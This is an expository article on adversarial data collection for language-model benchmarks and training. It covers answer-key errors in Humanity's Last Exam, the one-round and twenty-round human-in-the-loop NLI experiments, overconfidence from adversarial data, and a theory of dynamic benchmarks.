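Scores have since risen a long way. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4% in May 2026, and the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test was 54.8% that November. The early scores were therefore a poor guide to how long the test would stay hard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the early scores were low "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. But they also present the scores as showing "a marked gap" between models and human experts. The questions' difficulty may well justify part of that claim, but Bowman's objection to reading such scores as measures of ability applies here too.

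### Wrong answers in the answer key

A filter of this kind also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models fail 15% of the other 950. About 143 sound questions pass, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong official answers rises from 5% to about 26% before anyone reviews them. These numbers are invented, but the overall pass rate of 19% is close to HLE's.

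HLE's reviewers did not have to check every solution in full. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, examined the chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

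The exam's makers reached lower figures. They put expert disagreement at 15.4% in an audit of the public questions and at about 18% in a review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. They said that counting a question as faulty whenever a single expert objected would raise the second figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They argued that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments. The risk of missing a paper is a good reason to use several reviewers, but an unpublished experiment is less reassuring, because an answer that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for marking a model wrong.

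The largest audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions, with models flagging suspicious answers and suggesting repairs. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 668 exclude some questions with correct answers, because some of the revised questions had a flaw only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Many of the uncertain ones may also be fine.

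They then tested models on the text questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer they had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
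| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Correcting the errors raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points but changed the overall ranking only by breaking a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. For most models, the gain on the whole test is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the revisions affected scoring on roughly a quarter of the text questions.

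Models helped find the errors and propose the new answers, so the corrected key may match models' answers a little too often, which would inflate the gain. But experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

Bad labels also made models look more overconfident than they were. HLE compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions after the corrections. In many cases the model had apparently been confident and right while the answer key was wrong.

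These audits are strong evidence of label errors, but they don't show that the filter caused them. Questions at the edge of expert knowledge are hard to check however researchers collect them, and nobody has audited a matching sample of the rejected questions. The AFLite study compared questions before and after filtering, so it is better evidence that selecting for model failure concentrates disputed labels.

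The exam's makers are now correcting it through a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs, the September 2026 update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, this is another round of adversarial filtering, using newer models.

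## Training experiments: one round, twenty rounds and a theorem

Bowman rejected adversarial test sets but thought the method was promising for training. The early evidence for this was hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues improved a model by training it on adversarial examples, but those examples had different passages and different writers from the older ones, as well as being written against a live model. The researchers suspected that their writers had simply had a better incentive to do good work.

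### One round with random assignment

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela, Lipton and Yih (2021) randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a newer model of the same general kind), and the third wrote questions without a model. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the datasets should come from the live model and the effort to beat it, not from differences between the writers.

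Compared with models trained on ordinary questions, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on 12 outside datasets.

Kaushik and colleagues also separated two kinds of adversarial data. The "fooled" subsets contain only questions that the live model got wrong. The "random" subsets are samples of all the questions the same writers produced, whether or not they fooled the model. Comparing a random subset with the ordinary questions shows how people's writing changes when they are trying to beat a model, and comparing it with a fooled subset shows the added effect of selecting the model's failures. Most other studies mix these two effects together.

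One row of the results is about testing rather than training. The original BERT necessarily gave the exact answer to 0.0% of the questions that had fooled it. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which the question writers had not worked against, answered only 7.3% and 7.5% exactly. These two models therefore shared more than nine-tenths of BERT's errors, whereas model C in the invented example of models A to D shared half of A's.

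That counts against the fear that such questions exploit only one model's quirks, at least when the models are this similar. But the scores give little basis for ranking the models, since the 0.2-point gap between RoBERTa and ELECTRA is negligible. Exact match also counts an answer with one extra word as wrong, so some of these failures may be near misses.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round can't show what happens after a model has learned from its mistakes. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues argued that the method's benefits should appear over many rounds, which together might cover most of what the task requires. Kiela was again a co-author.

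Twenty rounds of NLI on all kinds of text would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers limited the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. The topics include Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever experiments, one of Napoleon's battles and a badly made squirrel cage. A model only had to decide whether a hypothesis definitely followed from the paragraph, which avoided arguments about whether to label a hypothesis "neutral" or "contradiction".

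They collected hypotheses in three ways at once, and each worker could take part in only one. Some workers wrote without a model. Others faced a copy of RoBERTa that never changed. The rest faced a copy that started out the same but was trained after every round on all the data collected so far. Workers who faced a model could earn the usual bonus for fooling it.

Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 over twenty rounds. Other workers then labelled them without seeing the writer's answer. The team kept a hypothesis if all three labellers agreed or, failing that, if four out of five did. This left 7,684 hypotheses written without a model, 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the updated one.

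Two hypotheses about Faraday from the last round illustrate the difference. A worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the paragraph nearly states. A worker facing the updated model wrote that Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", and the model got it wrong. To see that this hypothesis is true, a reader has to notice that Faraday's father was one of ten children.

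For the test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without consulting a model. They collected 15 labels for each and dropped 21 items on which too few people chose the intended answer. Human accuracy, measured with five further labels per item, was 93.2%.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then levelled off, while the adversarial data kept improving results for longer. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa trained on the updated-model data reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% for the latter. The fixed-model data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The adversarial data gave better final results even though checking had removed more of it, leaving the ordinary training set about 11% larger.

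An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so ten rounds against the updated model cost roughly as much as 20 ordinary rounds. Wallace and colleagues still judged the adversarial data better value, because more ordinary examples were adding so little by then. On a small budget, ordinary data is the better choice, because it was cheaper and worked better in the early rounds.

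### What the live model changed

Bowman and Dahl had worried that writers looking for a model's errors would produce a narrower range of examples. Wallace and colleagues checked this by comparing equal numbers of hypotheses from each method.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs used | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
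| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of high-overlap hypotheses that follow from the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The updated model did not make the data narrower, but the gain in variety is smaller than it looks. Hypotheses written against the updated model were about 20% longer than ordinary ones, and longer sentences contain more different words whatever their subject. The number of different words rose by only 7 or 8%, and the number of different word pairs by about 10%. The similarity score is more convincing. On that measure, the fixed model did slightly worse than no model, which fits the idea that writers tend to repeat what works when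 the model is never updated.

The last two rows concern artifacts. A model that never sees the passage does worse on both kinds of adversarial data than on the ordinary data, so the adversarial hypotheses reveal less about the answer. Part of that difference comes from the balance of labels. Always choosing the more common label would be right about 58.5% of the time on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the updated-model data. The bottom row covers hypotheses that take more than 90% of their words from the passage. Models often learn to predict that such hypotheses follow from the passage, and the adversarial data gave less support for that prediction.

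The bonus may also explain some of the improvement. Workers without a model could not earn it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the live model from that of the extra pay for success. People may have tried harder, as Nie and colleagues had suspected of their own data. That wouldn't make the data any less useful, but it would weaken the case that a model has to be in the loop.

Updating the model also accounts for only part of the gain. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a model that no writer had tried to fool, on the finished datasets. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The fixed-model data therefore produced more than half of the 2.7-point advantage that the updated-model data had over ordinary data.

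ALBERT's results are good evidence that the data was also useful to a model other than the one under attack. The reduction in errors shrank from 26% to 16%, so some of the benefit may have been specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT also scored higher on the ordinary data, so it had less room to improve.

### How far the result reaches

The one-round and 20-round studies mostly agree. In both, models trained on ordinary data did better at first. The later gain from adversarial data came on new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had looked for improvement on entirely different datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tested RoBERTa on other datasets, MNLI and HANS (which is designed to catch models that rely on word overlap), all three kinds of data left its performance about where it had started. Ordinary data did no better than adversarial data on these tests, so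 the result doesn't count against the adversarial method in particular. But nobody had shown that 20 rounds produce a model that is better at NLI in general.

The small number of passages may also have favoured the adversarial method. People wrote roughly 700 hypotheses for each passage, and those working without a model probably ran out of obvious things to say about Faraday's family well before that. With thousands of passages, ordinary data might keep helping for much longer. The authors reasonably hoped that their small task would imitate a large one run for years, but they called for repeating the experiment with more passages and on other tasks.

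The study also does not support training only on a model's failures, because its training sets kept every hypothesis that passed the label check, including many that had not fooled any model. One, from the last round against the updated model, wrongly described a 1900 public health meeting as being about yellow fever vaccines. The model classified it correctly, but it still went into the training set. These training sets are closer to what Kaushik and colleagues call "random" data than to their "fooled" data.

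The team judged its adversarial data by a fixed, expert-written test, which is close to what Bowman and Dahl recommended for benchmarks.

*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), a robotics study, uses the name more loosely. People deliberately disturbed a task while others recorded demonstrations for a robot to imitate. A robot model trained with about 20% of this data coped better with changes than one trained entirely on conventional demonstrations. The result supports collecting difficult and varied training data, but it doesn't replicate either language experiment, because the people were disrupting the task and not searching for a trained model's mistakes.

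### Confidence on ambiguous questions

Adversarial data collection can also have a side effect that accuracy scores don't show. People looking for examples where they disagree with a model may collect too many ambiguous ones. Checkers who then discard every example without clear agreement may leave too few ambiguous ones. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, tested how this affects a model's confidence by comparing three NLI models, one trained on ordinary data, one trained only on adversarial data and one trained on both.

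They found no clear difference in accuracy between models trained on ordinary data and models trained on adversarial data. But the model trained only on adversarial data was considerably more overconfident, especially on ambiguous examples, where a good model should spread its probability across the plausible answers. Mixing in ordinary data reduced the overconfidence. This is a practical reason to combine the two kinds of data, and it would not show up in the accuracy figures that the other training studies rely on.

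### A theory of alternating rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how much repeated rounds can improve models in principle. Bowman and Dahl's discussion partly inspired their work, but it is mainly about training. They count a benchmark as successful if it leads to better models, and do not consider whether its scores rank models correctly.

Their basic procedure is an idealized form of Dynabench:

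1. Train a model on the current data. It gets at most a share ε of that data wrong.
2. Have annotators find the cases in the whole task that this model gets wrong.
3. Mix those errors in equal parts with the original data and the errors from all earlier rounds, then train a new model on the mixture.

At the end, all the models vote on each case and the majority wins. If training were perfect (ε = 0), no model would repeat an earlier model's error. With three models, at most one could be wrong on any case, so the vote would always be right.

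Real training leaves some errors. Suppose the original data represents the task well. The first model is then wrong on at most ε of all cases. Its errors make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model can be wrong on at most 2ε of them, or it would exceed its limit of ε on the whole mixture. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only where at least two models fail:

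error of the three-model vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, this guarantees an error of no more than 0.11%, a large improvement for three rounds of work.

Further rounds may add little. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error stays at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are and however the organizers weight the data and the votes. This can happen when every model gets the same small group of examples wrong. Annotators report these examples each round, but among a much larger number of fresh mistakes. The next model can fix most of the fresh mistakes, miss the small group again and still stay within its permitted error. Voting doesn't help because every model misses the same group.

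This is a worst case, and later rounds could still help within the wide gap between 11ε² and ε²/8. To see whether stalls also happen without a constructed example, Shirali and colleagues simulated the procedure on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, then repeatedly gave more weight to whatever the latest model got wrong. The error of the vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. Runs that resembled the worst case in their early rounds also tended to end with more errors. However, the models were tiny and nobody wrote any new examples. The simulations show that the stall can occur naturally, but they are weak evidence of how soon it would affect a large pretrained model with human writers.

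Wrong or arbitrary labels make matters worse, for much the same reason that they collect in adversarial test sets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have labels chosen by a coin flip, and a model gets 98% of the other 900 right. It misses 18 of those and about 50 of the random ones, so nearly three-quarters of its errors come from random labels. After one round of equal mixing, the random questions make up about 42% of the training data instead of 10%. These numbers are invented, but Shirali and colleagues prove that such questions can come to make up a large fixed share of the data. Careful checking is the obvious defence, and the 20-round experiment included quite a lot of it.

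They also found a design that guarantees an error on the order of ε³ instead of ε². It runs the three-round procedure three times in sequence, treating the vote from each run as a single model whose errors are used in the next run, and a final vote combines the three results. The guarantee falls short of the ε⁴ that squaring the error twice would give. The design needs nine rounds of model building, and another layer would raise that to 27. Organizers can't save time by doing the runs in parallel, because annotators might find the same weaknesses in each.

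### Whether the theorem and the experiment conflict

A stall after three rounds is compatible with an experiment in which adversarial data pulled ahead only after the fourth, mainly because the theorem's floor on error is so low. Even if ε were 20%, ε²/8 would be only 0.5%. The best RoBERTa model in the 20-round experiment was wrong on 15.6% of the test, so it had plenty of room to improve before reaching any such floor. The theorem's positive result doesn't apply at error rates like these either, since 11ε² is smaller than ε only when ε is below about 9%.

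The theory also assumes unlimited data and annotators who find the full range of a model's errors in every round. A real round of 550 hypotheses finds only some of those errors, so later rounds can help just by finding more. And the bounds apply to a vote among the models from every round, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested single models trained on all the data collected so far.

Shirali and colleagues also present their results as a causal explanation for bottlenecks in earlier experiments. That explanation is harder to accept for these two language studies. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, too few for this kind of forgetting, and the 20-round data did not help on MNLI, whether or not it was collected with a model in the loop. A safer summary, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that progress "can stall after a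 few iterations".

The 20-round experiment ended when accuracy on the validation data began to level off, with the best RoBERTa model still almost nine points below people. The slowdown could have been an early sign of the stall that the theory describes, or RoBERTa may have learned most of what it could from ten paragraphs. ALBERT scored slightly higher on the same data, at 85.8%, which is weak evidence for the second explanation.
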